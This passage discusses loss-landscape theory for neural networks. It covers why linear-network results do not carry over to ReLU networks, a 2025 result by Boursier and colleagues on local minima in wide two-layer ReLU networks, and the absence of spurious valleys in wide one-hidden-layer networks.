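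The case for linear networks as a model rests more on their training behaviour than on the theorem about local minima. The plateaus and sudden drops that Saxe and colleagues derived also appeared in a tanh network. Kamber and Parhi give a structural reason to study the linear case. The weights of a ReLU network can be divided into regions where each unit is active on a fixed set of examples, and within each region the network acts as a linear model. But in general each example has its own set of active units, so the loss is not a function of one product of matrices, and the proofs for linear networks do not carry over. Kawaguchi's ReLU corollary avoided this problem only by assuming that the active units do not depend on the weights.

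Kamber and Parhi also describe a 2025 result by Boursier and colleagues, which shows that if a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay is wide enough, every local minimum in almost all of these regions is global. The few remaining regions may still contain many non-global minima, so the result does not mean that almost all local minima are global. Training may also be drawn to those remaining regions.

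Wide nonlinear networks do have a weaker property, the absence of spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a connected component, containing no global minimum, of the set of weights with loss at or below some level. Yun and colleagues cite a proof that networks with one hidden layer have no spurious valleys if they have at least as many hidden units as training examples. In such a network, there is a path from any non-global minimum to a global minimum along which the loss never rises, though it may first have to cross a flat region where the gradient is zero. Sun and colleagues report that sigmoid networks of any width can have non-global minima for some targets, so extra width can guarantee such a path without removing the minima.
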